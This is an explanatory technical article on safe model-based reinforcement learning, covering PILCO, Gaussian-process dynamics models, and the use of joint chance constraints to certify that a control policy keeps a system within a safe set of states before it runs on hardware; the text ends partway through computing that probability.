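# Safety in reinforcement learning as probabilistic limits on states, checked before a policy is deployed

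## Background: learning a policy with a model of the system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score better. When the program controls a physical machine, a bad trial can break it. Methods in safe reinforcement learning are designed to limit the damage, both during learning and in the finished controller.

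The usual teaching example is a cart on a track with a pole standing on it. The pole turns freely on a hinge, so it stays up only if the cart moves underneath it. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* is a version used as a standard test problem. Its *state*, the list of numbers that describes the system at a given moment, consists of the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. At each time step the program picks an *action*, here a push of fixed force to the left or right, and gets a *reward*, a number that scores the step (+1 for every step). The *policy* is the rule that turns the current state into an action, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and its *trajectory* is the sequence of states along the way. A *Cart Pole* episode stops when the pole leans more than 12 degrees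 from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Much of the control literature instead uses episodes of a fixed length, T steps, and minimises *costs*, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, described pole balancing as the task of keeping the state out of certain regions, where any trajectory that avoids them is acceptable. His learner, a pair of small neural networks, had no description of those regions. Its only feedback was a failure signal, which was −1 when the pole passed 12 degrees or the cart reached the end of the track, and 0 otherwise. Pushing the cart at random led to about 40,000 failures over 500,000 time steps. The better of Anderson's two designs learned to balance the pole for an average of 120,000 steps per attempt, but it failed about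 8,000 times per run while learning.

In a simulation, 8,000 failures use some computer time. On hardware, every attempt takes several seconds and adds wear (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017, *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*), even if nothing breaks. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) reports that learning to drive a simulated car up a hill, one of the simplest tasks in the field, often took tens of trials and sometimes thousands. It concludes that methods needing this many trials were largely useless for machines that wear out quickly, such as cheap robots. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), gives costly hardware failures as a reason to demand safety during learning as well as afterwards.

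A large penalty for bad states does not solve this on its own, because the learner receives the penalty only after the system has entered a bad state. Until the first crash, nothing in the recorded data distinguishes the route to the crash from any other route, so the penalty cannot yet have changed the policy. Anderson's networks had to fail before they could predict failure, and only then did the prediction spread back to earlier states. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox, in *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, made the same complaint about robots, that the textbook learner finds obstacles by running into them. The engineer often knows where the obstacles are but lacks a way to work out, before acting, whether a given policy will hit one.

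*Model-free* methods improve the policy directly from trajectories on the system. *Model-based* methods, as the term is used here, first learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then try out policies inside it. Polymenakos (2020) lists two advantages of this approach in *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. The learner needs fewer runs on the real system, and the model stays useful when the task changes. A robot that has to follow a new path still has the same arms and motors, whereas a model-free learner would start again almost from nothing. A common argument against model-based methods is that an accurate model of everything the system might do can be much harder to learn than one good policy. For safety, though, a model has an advantage that model-free learning cannot easily match, because it can be used to predict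 how a policy will behave before anyone runs it.

Control engineers have long worked this way, using models they wrote themselves. According to Brunke and colleagues, control theory starts from a given model and offers guarantees under known operating conditions, while reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts well to new situations but gives up formal guarantees. They add that any guarantee can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. With a learned model, the most important assumption is that the model is close enough to the real system.

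Early in learning, the program usually has only a few observations, and many different functions fit them. If it picks one of these functions and plans with it, the predictions far from the data are more or less arbitrary, and nothing in the output marks them as such. Deisenroth and Rasmussen call this problem model bias. They address it by keeping every function that plausibly fits the observations and representing the differences among their predictions as a variance.

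### Gaussian process regression

A *Gaussian process* is a regression method that does this in closed form. For a control problem, each training input $\tilde{x}_i$ is a state and an action joined into one list, and the target $y_i$ is the change in one coordinate of the state over the next time step. Each state coordinate has its own Gaussian process.

The method needs a rule for how strongly the values of the unknown function at two different inputs are related before any data come in. This rule is the *kernel*, and Deisenroth and Rasmussen use the common choice

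$$k(\tilde{x}, \tilde{x}') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{x}-\tilde{x}')^\top \Lambda^{-1} (\tilde{x}-\tilde{x}')\right).$$

Here $\alpha^2$ is the variance of the function before any data is observed, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of squared *length-scales*, one per input coordinate. A length-scale is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. The covariance between the function's values at two inputs is near $\alpha^2$ when the inputs are close together and falls to near zero when they are many length-scales apart. Using this kernel therefore means assuming that similar states and actions have similar consequences.

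Given $n$ observations, the prediction at a new input $\tilde{x}_*$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean and variance

$$m(\tilde{x}_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$v(\tilde{x}_*) = k_{**} - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The vector $y$ holds the observed targets, and $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The vector $k_*$ holds the kernel values between the new input and each training input, and $k_{**} = \alpha^2$ is the kernel value of the new input with itself. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the observation noise.

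The mean is a weighted sum of the changes seen so far. The variance is $\alpha^2$ before any data are seen, and the second term subtracts the part that the data explain. Far from the data, every entry of $k_*$ is close to zero, so the variance returns to nearly $\alpha^2$. For example, with a single observation, $\alpha = 1$, one input coordinate, a length-scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the predictive variance is about 0.01 at the observed input, 0.64 one length-scale away and 0.9999 three length-scales away. The mean also returns to zero far from the data, and because the targets are *changes* in the state, the model then predicts that the system stays where it is.

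The targets $y$ do not appear in the variance formula. The variance depends on where the observations lie, and only indirectly on their values, through $\alpha$, the length-scales and $\sigma_w$. Deisenroth and Rasmussen set these by *evidence maximisation*, choosing the values under which the observed data are most probable. A small variance is therefore reliable only if the kernel suits the system. If a wheel hits a kerb somewhere between two closely spaced observations, a smooth kernel will give a confident prediction there that will be wrong. Polymenakos acknowledges that the smoothness assumption lets the method learn from very little data but also makes abrupt changes hard to handle.

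### Lack of data and randomness in the system

The variance $v$ concerns the function itself. The real system may also be random, so that the same action in the same state leads to slightly different results each time. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, write the system as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action, $f$ an unknown function and $w$ Gaussian noise. Uncertainty about $f$ comes from lack of data, and statisticians call it epistemic. The spread of $w$ belongs to the system, and the corresponding word is aleatoric. The variance of a prediction for the next state is the sum of the two, $v + \sigma_w^2$ for each coordinate.

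More data reduce $v$ but not the noise variance. In the example above, repeating the observation 100 times at the same input brings $v$ down from about 0.01 to about 0.0001, while the noise variance stays at 0.01. The reduction is also local, so a hundred observations in one corner of the state space barely reduce $v$ in the opposite corner. This difference matters for safety because it affects what to do when a policy looks risky. If the policy looks risky because there are no data on the states it would visit, more data may show that it is safe. But when the apparent risk comes from noise, only a policy that stays farther from the forbidden states will help.

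Noise is harder to isolate on a real machine than the equation suggests, because the model treats as noise everything that it cannot explain from the state and the action, including patterns that better-chosen state variables might have captured. The robot arm in the experiments of Deisenroth and colleagues cost about $370, and a tap on its base made the gripper swing in a radius of about 2 cm. The standard deviation of the noise, estimated from the data with Gaussian processes, was between 0.5 and 2 cm, depending on the direction. This estimate included the effects of delays, synchronisation errors and image-processing errors as well as the shaking of the arm.

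### The PILCO loop

Deisenroth and Rasmussen published PILCO ("probabilistic inference for learning control") in 2011, and the later work on safety kept almost all of its structure.

1. Apply random actions to the real system and record what happens.
2. Fit the Gaussian processes to all data recorded so far.
3. Improve the policy inside the model. For the current policy parameters $\theta$, predict the distribution of the state at every step of an episode, and from these distributions compute the expected total cost $J(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]$. Then compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$, adjust $\theta$, and repeat until the cost stops falling.
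4. Run the resulting policy on the real system for one episode, add the new data to the old, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is fast partly because all its trial and error happens on a computer. The program makes long-range predictions by feeding each one-step prediction into the next. Because the predictions come from differentiable formulas, the program can also save time by computing exact gradients of its approximate cost instead of simulating thousands of random trajectories.

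Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a physical cart whose pole initially hung down, so the policy had to swing the pole up and then balance it. PILCO found a working policy with 305 adjustable parameters after 17.5 seconds of total experience. On this task, it needed at least ten times less interaction than any other method they could find that also learned from scratch.

PILCO needed the model's variance to learn the simulated swing-up. In the 2015 paper, Deisenroth and colleagues ran the task with the full Gaussian process and with only its mean, which discards the model uncertainty. Learning succeeded in 94.52% of cases with the uncertainty and in none without it. Random pushes rarely bring the pole near the upright position, so the first models have to extrapolate to get there, and a model without variance makes wildly wrong predictions with full confidence. This is evidence that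 the variance is useful for finding policies, but it does not settle whether the variance is accurate enough to certify one, which is a stricter requirement. An error in $f$ is the same each time the system returns to the same place, and it can push in one direction for a whole episode. PILCO instead treats it as noise that takes a new value at every step. Deisenroth and Rasmussen concede that this can understate the model uncertainty, although they think that another of their approximations usually errs towards caution.

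Learning from few trials is also different from learning safely. In a simulation of a robotic unicycle, PILCO needed only about 20 trials, but each trial ended when part of the machine hit the ground, and the first five, which used random actions, ended quickly. The cost function can also draw the search towards unfamiliar states. PILCO's cost is close to its maximum everywhere except near the target. If a policy is likely to miss the target, a wide predicted distribution gives it some chance of reaching the low-cost region, so the expected cost is lower where the model is more uncertain. Visiting uncertain regions helps learning because it yields data that reduce the uncertainty, but it is dangerous for a machine with forbidden states because the model is least able to rule out an accident there.

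Engineers who know where the obstacles are can add a penalty for them to the cost. PILCO evaluates the cost inside the model, so the penalty can influence the policy before the first collision. The robot-arm work did this, and in their later paper Deisenroth and colleagues reported that the method had found paths around obstacles without a single collision, even during training. But the penalty is only one term in a sum, so a policy with a fair chance of hitting something can still have a lower total cost than a safer one if it is expected to get much closer to the target. Deisenroth and colleagues wrote that their method discourages collisions but does not strictly exclude them. Step 4 runs the policy from step 3 regardless of how likely it is to cause a collision.

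The safety method adds a test between those two steps. The designer first specifies which states are acceptable. The program learns a dynamics model from data and uses it to estimate, for each candidate policy, the probability that the system would leave the acceptable states at any point in an episode. If the estimate is low enough, the policy may run on the real system, and the data from that run improve the model. Otherwise, the search resumes with more weight on safety. Kyriakos Polymenakos, Alessandro Abate and Stephen Roberts developed the idea at Oxford. Polymenakos and Roberts first presented it in a 2017 talk, *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models*, at a workshop on machine learning in safety-critical environments. Polymenakos's 2020 thesis also lists Abate as an author of the talk. Polymenakos and colleagues presented the conference paper in 2019 at AAMAS, a meeting on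 autonomous agents. The thesis combines this work with SafePILCO, a public software tool written with Nikitas Rontsis, and a later method for bounding the error of predictions over several steps.

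## What the constraint says: staying in a safe set with high probability

The designer starts by dividing the possible states into two groups. The *safe set* S contains every acceptable state, and its complement D contains all the others. One test problem in Polymenakos's thesis has two cars approaching a junction, and the program works the accelerator and brake of the first car. The state is a list of four numbers, the position and velocity of each car, with the junction at position zero. The cars must never be at the junction together, so a state is safe if at least one of them is farther away than some distance $a$, for which Polymenakos suggests 10 metres:

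$$S = \{x : |x^1| > a \ \text{ or } \ |x^3| > a\}.$$

Here $x^1$ and $x^3$ are the positions of the two cars. On a plot with one position on each axis, D is a square around the origin. The velocities are part of the state but do not appear in the condition.

The thesis requires either S or D to be a box, a region with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. This is because the probability of landing in a box is much easier to compute. A designer can cover a forbidden region of another shape with several boxes, but the boxes will usually rule out some harmless states too.

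A policy with parameters $\theta$, run for T steps, produces a trajectory $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Noise and small differences in the starting state make the trajectory vary from one episode to the next. The probability that it stays safe throughout is

$$Q(\theta) = \Pr(x_1 \in S, \dots, x_T \in S) = \int_S \dots \int_S p(x_1, \dots, x_T)\, dx_1 \dots dx_T,$$

where $p$ is the joint probability density of all T states. The safety requirement is

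$$Q(\theta) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The *risk tolerance* ε is the highest acceptable probability of a violation in one episode. Any visit to D, however short, is a violation. In the junction problem ε is 0.10, so a policy must keep the cars apart for the whole episode with at least 90% probability. Control theorists call this requirement a *joint chance constraint*. It is "joint" because a single probability covers all T states.

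The letter ε has two opposite meanings in the original work. In their 2019 paper, Polymenakos and colleagues wrote the requirement as $Q(\theta) > \varepsilon$, where ε is the probability of safety that a policy had to exceed. The thesis uses $Q(\theta) > 1 - \varepsilon$, where ε is the risk the designer tolerates. Putting the thesis's value of 0.10 into the earlier formula would allow a policy that causes a violation in almost 90% of episodes. From here on, ε means the tolerated risk.

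No policy could meet the constraint with ε = 0, even one that left the car parked. The model's predictions are Gaussian, and a Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so every prediction gives some probability to D. If the predicted position is three standard deviations inside a limit, the probability of being beyond the limit is about 0.13%. At six standard deviations it is about one in a billion. Some of this leftover probability is an artefact of the Gaussian assumption, since a real car cannot travel across town in one time step. Polymenakos gives the model's imperfection as a second reason to accept less than certainty. $Q(\theta)$ describes the policy on the real system, where its value isn't known in advance, so the check has to use an estimate from the learned model.

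### Four kinds of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven mathematical forms of safety constraint, including the joint chance constraint. Three alternatives are useful for comparison.

A *per-step constraint* limits the probability of being in D at each time step separately, requiring $\Pr(x_t \notin S) \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$. The probabilistic constraints in the review by Brunke and colleagues have this form.

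An *expected-cost constraint* limits an average over episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(x_t, u_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $c$ is a safety cost for the state and action at each step and $d$ is the limit. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one, the sum is the number of unsafe steps in the episode.

An *almost-sure constraint* requires the cost to stay below its limit with probability 1 at every step. For a fixed, finite number of steps, this is the same as requiring the cost to stay below its limit for the whole episode with probability 1, so joint and per-step constraints are equivalent when the tolerated risk is zero.

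Two policies run in episodes of 100 steps. Policy A enters the unsafe set in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps. Policy B enters it in 50% of episodes, for one step each time, and that step is equally likely to be any of the 100. The expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for B.

| Constraint | Limit in this example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
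| Joint chance | violation in at most 10% of episodes | 1%: passes | 50%: fails |
| Per-step | at most 1% at any step | at most 1%: passes | 0.5%: passes |
| Expected cost | at most 0.5 unsafe steps per episode | 0.5: passes | 0.5: passes |
| Almost-sure | no violations, with probability 1 | fails | fails |

If D stands for a collision, B crashes in half of its episodes and A in one in a hundred, yet they have the same expected count and both satisfy the per-step constraint. A stricter per-step limit could even rule out A and allow B, because A's probability can reach 1% at some steps while B's is 0.5% at every step. A policy that crashed in every episode, at a random step, would also satisfy the 1% per-step limit. This is why all the states of an episode are put under one probability. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) point out in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via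 Primal-Dual Methods* that the joint requirement is stricter than a per-step one at the same tolerance.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object to expected-cost constraints on similar grounds, because a policy can violate safety in every trajectory and still satisfy the constraint if the total cost stays below the limit. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety: guaranteeing that the constraints hold, satisfying them with a stated probability, and only encouraging the system to satisfy them. They put expected-cost constraints in the lowest level, along with penalties.

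Expected-cost constraints are nevertheless among the most popular. Wachi and colleagues explain that a total expected cost has the same mathematical form as a total expected reward, so most existing algorithms and theory carry over. Joint chance constraints are hard to handle directly, and most work on them relies on approximations or strong assumptions.

The almost-sure constraint suits cases where one failure ends the mission. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give the example of a Mars rover, for which safety on average is of little use. They also show how hard it is to guarantee this constraint with a learned model. The safety cost is not known beforehand, so their method estimates it with an error bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number. The resulting guarantee therefore holds only with high probability,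 although the constraint requires safety with probability 1. A stricter constraint also usually lowers the reward.

### From an expected count to a probability

Since expected costs are easier to optimise, it would be convenient to get a joint chance constraint out of one. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. A violation occurs exactly when N is at least 1. The quantity that equals 1 when there is a violation and 0 otherwise can never be larger than N, so its average cannot be larger than the average of N:

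$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(x_t \notin S).$$

This is the *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality. It holds no matter how strongly the steps depend on one another. Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below ε therefore also keeps the probability of a violation at or below ε.

The bound is looser when violations last longer, because the expected count is the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have one. For policy B that average is 1, so the bound equals the true probability of 50%. For policy A it is 50, so the bound is 50% although the true probability is 1%. With ε = 0.10, both policies would fail the converted constraint, even though A is well within the tolerance.

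Paternain and colleagues used the inequality to convert the joint chance constraint into a limit that can be used in learning. The average fraction of safe steps must be at least $1 - \varepsilon/T$, where T is the number of states per episode, excluding the starting state (they include it, so they have T + 1). For 100 steps and ε = 0.10, the limit is 99.9%, which Policy A misses with 99.5%. They proved that any policy that meets the limit also satisfies the joint chance constraint, and that such a policy exists if some policy has a violation probability of at most ε/T, here 0.1%. When no policy is that safe, the converted problem may have no solution, even if many policies satisfy the original constraint.

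Chen and colleagues put a bound on the reward that the conversion can cost. Let $P^*$ be the best achievable return, or total expected reward, under the joint chance constraint, and $\hat{P}^*$ the best under the converted one. Then

$$\hat{P}^* \le P^* \le \hat{P}^* + \hat{\lambda}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T-1}{T}.$$

The multiplier $\hat{\lambda}$ is the return lost per unit of tightening the converted limit. When safety is easy to achieve, $\hat{\lambda}$ is small and the conversion loses little return, but when safety conflicts strongly with the task, the upper bound allows a large loss. The result assumes that the policy class can represent any policy, and it allows a small extra error for classes that can do so only approximately.

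Chen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of constraint in experiments. The standard algorithms that learn without a dynamics model had lacked a formula for the gradient of the joint probability with respect to the policy parameters, which was one reason for using costs instead. They derived one and tested two versions of it on a simulated lunar lander, which had to keep its speed below 0.9 at every step. The target was 95% safe episodes. Without any constraint, 84.3% of episodes were safe. An expected-cost constraint raised this to 89.0%, and the two versions of the probabilistic constraint reached 93.3% and 95.3%. In a simulated driving task, the probabilistic constraint gave 99.06% safe episodes and a return of 14.62, compared with 89.38% and 7.85 for the cost constraint.

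These results favour constraining the probability directly, but they do not isolate the effect of the constraint. In the driving task, the two policies also came from different learning algorithms. In the lander task, the theorem guarantees that at least 95% of episodes are safe if the policy meets the cost limit converted from that probability. Only 89.0% of the cost-constrained lander's episodes were safe, so either its limit was looser or the learner failed to meet it.

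Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) had the opposite experience in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained policies in simulation for a humanoid robot and a small drone. The direct probabilistic constraint tended to stall learning, and they suspect that its signal was too sparse. It gives a single yes or no per episode, whereas a cost at every step shows where things went wrong. They therefore used a converted cost and proved its guarantee in an appendix. An unsafe step costs $1 - \varepsilon/T$ and a safe step costs $-\varepsilon/T$, so an episode of $T$ steps with $N$ unsafe ones costs $N - \varepsilon$ in total. Keeping the average total at or below zero is the same as keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\varepsilon$. By the union bound, the probability of any unsafe step in the episode is then also at most $\varepsilon$. Mestres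 and colleagues stress that this condition is sufficient for the joint chance constraint but not equivalent to it.

In practice, they got better results with a *discount*, a factor γ slightly below 1 that multiplies the cost once more at each step, so later steps count for less. Discounting weakens the guarantee because a policy can delay violations until late in the episode, when they add less to the total cost. The appendix gives the exact loss. With ε = 0.10, 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed limit on the probability of a violation rises from 10% to about 17%. Over 500 steps, the length of their humanoid episodes, the same discount would raise the limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The designer can restore the original guarantee by tightening the cost limit, but this makes the constraint more conservative.

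A learned dynamics model avoids part of this difficulty. It can estimate the joint probability in a way that changes smoothly with the policy parameters, so the learner does not have to wait to see whether each episode stays in the safe set. SafePILCO therefore works with $Q(\theta)$ itself.

### Other notions of safety

All of these constraints presuppose that somebody has decided which states or costs are bad. Polymenakos reviews several notions of safety that start elsewhere.

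One way to define safety is to set a floor on the return. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, and a policy with an excellent average can still do terribly in some episodes. Learners also try out poor policies during training. For a program that trades shares, where the return is money, a limit on how much it can lose in an episode covers most of what its owner cares about, and the designer does not have to list any forbidden states. But a floor can only protect against harms that reduce the reward. A robot that hits something on the way may still stay above the floor if it earns enough by finishing early. A designer who fixes this by adding a large penalty for collisions has to decide which states are bad after all.

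Another notion of safety, called *ergodicity*, lets the learner explore a state only if it can return to earlier states afterward. This rules out states that a system can enter but never leave, such as a broken arm on a robot that cannot repair itself, or an empty trading account. It is attractive for systems that run continuously and never reset between episodes, and it also rules out some disasters that nobody thought to forbid. Polymenakos objects that the mathematical description of a task rarely includes everything that can go wrong. If the state doesn't record the arm's condition, a broken arm looks reversible. A strict version would also prohibit harmless changes that are permanent. For example, a spacecraft could not burn fuel, because it could never return to a state with a full tank.

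*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. It can express simple statements such as "the system is in S at every step up to T", and also rules that no fixed set of states can capture, such as that a valve must open within five steps of a pressure alarm, or that a robot must visit the charging station before entering the corridor. Some methods translate the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that tracks progress toward satisfying the formula, and combine it with the description of the task. Others use a solver to construct a set of policies that meet a probabilistic requirement, then search that set for the policy with the lowest cost. The thesis's example of this second approach, a method by Junges and colleagues, assumes a known model of the system, which a SafePILCO user does not have.

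A safe set with a risk tolerance is less expressive than temporal logic and requires more foresight than a rule about returning. However, an engineer can often write it in a few lines, as limits on positions, angles or temperatures, and then use a learned model to estimate a single number, the probability of staying within those limits.

### Hard cases

Suppose an episode ends with a car 15 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop and will crash just after the episode ends. If S excludes only contact with the wall, the last state is safe and the episode contains no violation. If the car were in the same state in the middle of an episode, the crash would fall within the T steps and count as a violation. The constraint in the junction problem also misses crashes just after the end,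 because its safe set ignores velocities.

The designer can close the gap by forbidding every state from which the car can no longer stop, meaning those where the distance to the wall is less than $v^2/2b$ for speed $v$ and braking rate $b$. This boundary is curved, so boxes can only approximate it. A more general remedy is to require the last state to lie in an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves while a given controller, here the brakes, is running. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues consider states with no safe action left to be the biggest difficulty in their problem, so they assume an emergency stop that works from any state and returns the system to its starting point. This is reasonable for a robot in a laboratory with a person standing by, but a car at 20 metres per second has no such stop. They concede that the stop can be too expensive in a hazardous environment.

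A different problem arises when the harm depends on history. A motor at full load is fine for a minute and burns out after ten. A metal joint may break under a force that it has already withstood a thousand times. In such cases the same current reading can be safe or dangerous, and the definition examines each state on its own. The usual answer is to add the relevant history to the state. The survey by Wachi and colleagues contains a construction that does this for any harm that accumulates. Without discounting, it works as follows. The designer sets a total budget $\xi$ for the episode and adds a variable $\eta$ for the part that remains:

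$$\eta_1 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - c(x_t, u_t).$$

Because the costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when $\eta$ never falls below zero. The limit on total cost is therefore a limit on one coordinate of the state, and it has the box shape that SafePILCO requires.

Adding the extra variable requires someone to know how to compute the cost, and it gives the model one more coordinate to predict. But leaving it out may make the model's predictions wrong as well as the constraint. PILCO assumes that the current state and action contain everything relevant to the next state, which Polymenakos calls a strong assumption. If overheating also weakens a motor, a model that omits the motor's temperature will mispredict the motion. Adding a missing quantity is much harder when no sensor measures it.

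Harms that nobody listed are more troublesome. None of the four numbers in the junction problem describes a pedestrian, so a policy could run over a pedestrian in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. A less drastic example comes from Polymenakos's work with a simulated two-jointed swimming robot, a standard test task that comes without safety constraints. In many unconstrained runs, the robot bent its first joint with full force, gained speed and reward early, and then got stuck in that position, often with the motors still pushing. Polymenakos reasoned that joints pushed to the end of their range can be damaged, and added limits on the joint angles, which are easy to write down once somebody has thought of them.

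A cautious designer can make S a small box around conditions already known to be acceptable, instead of making D a list of known dangers. Unfamiliar readings then count as violations by default. This protects against unforeseen harms that show up in the measured coordinates, but it also forbids a lot of harmless behaviour. It does not protect the pedestrian, because neither the constraint nor a certificate based on it can protect against a harm that does not show up in the state.

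The example of policies A and B also suggests a weakness in the joint chance constraint, which ignores how long a violation lasts. A's violations are rare but last half the episode. Ignoring duration is right for collisions, where the first contact does the damage, but it may not suit a building. In another of Polymenakos's test problems, the temperature of a room must stay below 20.5 °C, with a measurement every 15 minutes. A single reading of 20.6 °C and a whole day at 30 °C each count as one violation. After the episodes have run, Polymenakos reports both the number of episodes with a violation and the number of unsafe steps.

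The designer can account for duration in advance by adding a counter to the state that records how many steps in a row the room has been too warm, and forbidding only values above, say, four. Adding an expected-cost constraint alongside the chance constraint would also work. To handle differences in severity, Paternain and colleagues allow several safe sets, each with its own tolerance, so a room might be allowed to exceed 20.5 °C in 10% of episodes but 25 °C in only 0.1%. SafePILCO is less flexible because it combines everything into one probability per episode. Polymenakos acknowledges that this prevents the designer from setting different safety requirements for different steps.

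The constraint also doesn't cover what happens between steps. The trajectory is a list of states at fixed moments, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second with two steps per second moves 10 metres between states. It could pass through a narrow obstacle without a single state in D. Shorter steps reduce the problem, as does widening the forbidden box by the distance the car can cover in one step.

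Finally, the definition does not set ε, so someone has to choose it. A tolerance of 0.10 is harmless at a simulated junction but would be unacceptable at a real one. The choice also depends on the length of the episode. A 1% risk per ten-second episode is far laxer than a 1% risk per ten-hour shift, which contains 3,600 such episodes. The people who choose ε may not be the ones near the machine, and the definition does not require the designer to consult those who are.

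The best argument for ε is that it is much easier to understand than the usual alternative, a penalty weight in the reward. Choosing a weight also means deciding how much risk is acceptable, but Paternain and colleagues note that the weight has no straightforward relation to the resulting probability of staying safe. They also note that a large weight can produce a policy that is safe only because it never completes the task. A bystander who knows nothing about the algorithm can object to "one collision in ten crossings" far more easily than to a penalty weight of 10.

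## Computing the probability of a violation from the model

To estimate $Q(\theta)$, the probability that a whole episode stays in the safe set, Polymenakos and colleagues use the learned model to predict a Gaussian distribution for the state at every step. They then compute how much of each Gaussian's probability mass lies inside the safe set and multiply the results.

### Predicting several steps ahead

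The Gaussian processes predict how the state changes over one time step, given a known current state and action. When predicting a whole episode, the state and action are not known, because the starting state varies a little between episodes and each later state is itself a prediction.

The action is uncertain too, because the policy computes it from the state. In SafePILCO, the policy is either a linear function of the state or a sum of bell-shaped functions centred on different states. A sine function then keeps the action within its limits. Both kinds of policy have formulas for the mean and variance of the action when the state is Gaussian. The program can therefore represent the state and action together as one Gaussian input $\tilde{x}$ with mean $\tilde{\mu}$ and covariance $\tilde{\Sigma}$.

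To predict the change $\Delta_t$ from an uncertain input, the program has to average over all the inputs that are possible:

$$p(\Delta_t) = \int p(\Delta_t \mid \tilde{x})\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde{x} \mid \tilde{\mu}, \tilde{\Sigma})\, d\tilde{x}.$$

The prediction for a single input is Gaussian, but an average of many Gaussians with different means and variances usually isn't. It may be lopsided or have two humps, and the integral has no closed form. The next step would have to start from this irregular distribution, which makes its integral even harder.

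*Moment matching* avoids this by computing the mean and variance of the irregular distribution and putting the Gaussian with the same mean and variance in its place. With the squared exponential kernel, both have exact formulas. The mean of the change in one coordinate is

$$\mu_\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i w_i, \qquad \beta = (K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$w_i = \alpha^2 \,|\tilde{\Sigma}\Lambda^{-1} + I|^{-1/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{\mu})^\top(\tilde{\Sigma} + \Lambda)^{-1}(\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{\mu})\right).$$

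This is the ordinary prediction with a flatter and wider kernel. If $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is zero, $w_i$ is just the kernel value between the mean input and the $i$-th observation. The variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{var}[f(\tilde{x})] = \mathbb{E}[v(\tilde{x})] + \mathrm{var}[m(\tilde{x})].$$

The first part is the model's own variance, averaged over the possible inputs. The second comes from not knowing the input, since the mean prediction varies from one input to another.

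The one-observation model from the background section shows the size of the effect. Suppose the observed change was 1. At the observed input, the model predicts a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 0.01. If the input is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one length-scale around the same point, the mean drops to 0.70 and the variance rises to 0.50. Of that variance, 0.43 comes from the first part and 0.08 from the second (the unrounded parts sum to about 0.50).

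The program then adds the change to the previous state. With noise included in $\Sigma_\Delta$, the updates are

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \mu_\Delta,$$

$$\Sigma_t = \Sigma_{t-1} + \Sigma_\Delta + C + C^\top, \qquad C = \mathrm{cov}[x_{t-1}, \Delta_t].$$

The covariance $C$ accounts for feedback in the prediction. For example, if a policy always removes half of the deviation from the target in a single coordinate, then $\Delta_t = -0.5\,x_{t-1}$, which gives $\Sigma_\Delta = 0.25\,\Sigma_{t-1}$ and $C = -0.5\,\Sigma_{t-1}$. The new variance is a quarter of the old one. Without $C$, it would have grown by a quarter. A policy that corrects errors can therefore keep the predicted distribution narrow over a long episode.

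Each coordinate has its own Gaussian process, but the predictions for different coordinates are not independent when the input is uncertain. If a car may be going faster than expected, its position and its braking are both likely to differ from the mean prediction. The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma_\Delta$ are the covariances between these predictions, and they also have exact formulas.

Repeating the update T times gives a mean and a covariance for every step of the episode. The procedure uses no random draws, so the same policy and model always produce the same prediction. However, the program discards the shape of the distribution at every step, which can cause serious errors in some systems.

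### From Gaussians to one probability

The probability of being safe at step $t$ is the part of the predicted Gaussian that lies in the safe set:

$$q(x_t) = \int_S \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_t, \Sigma_t)\, dx.$$

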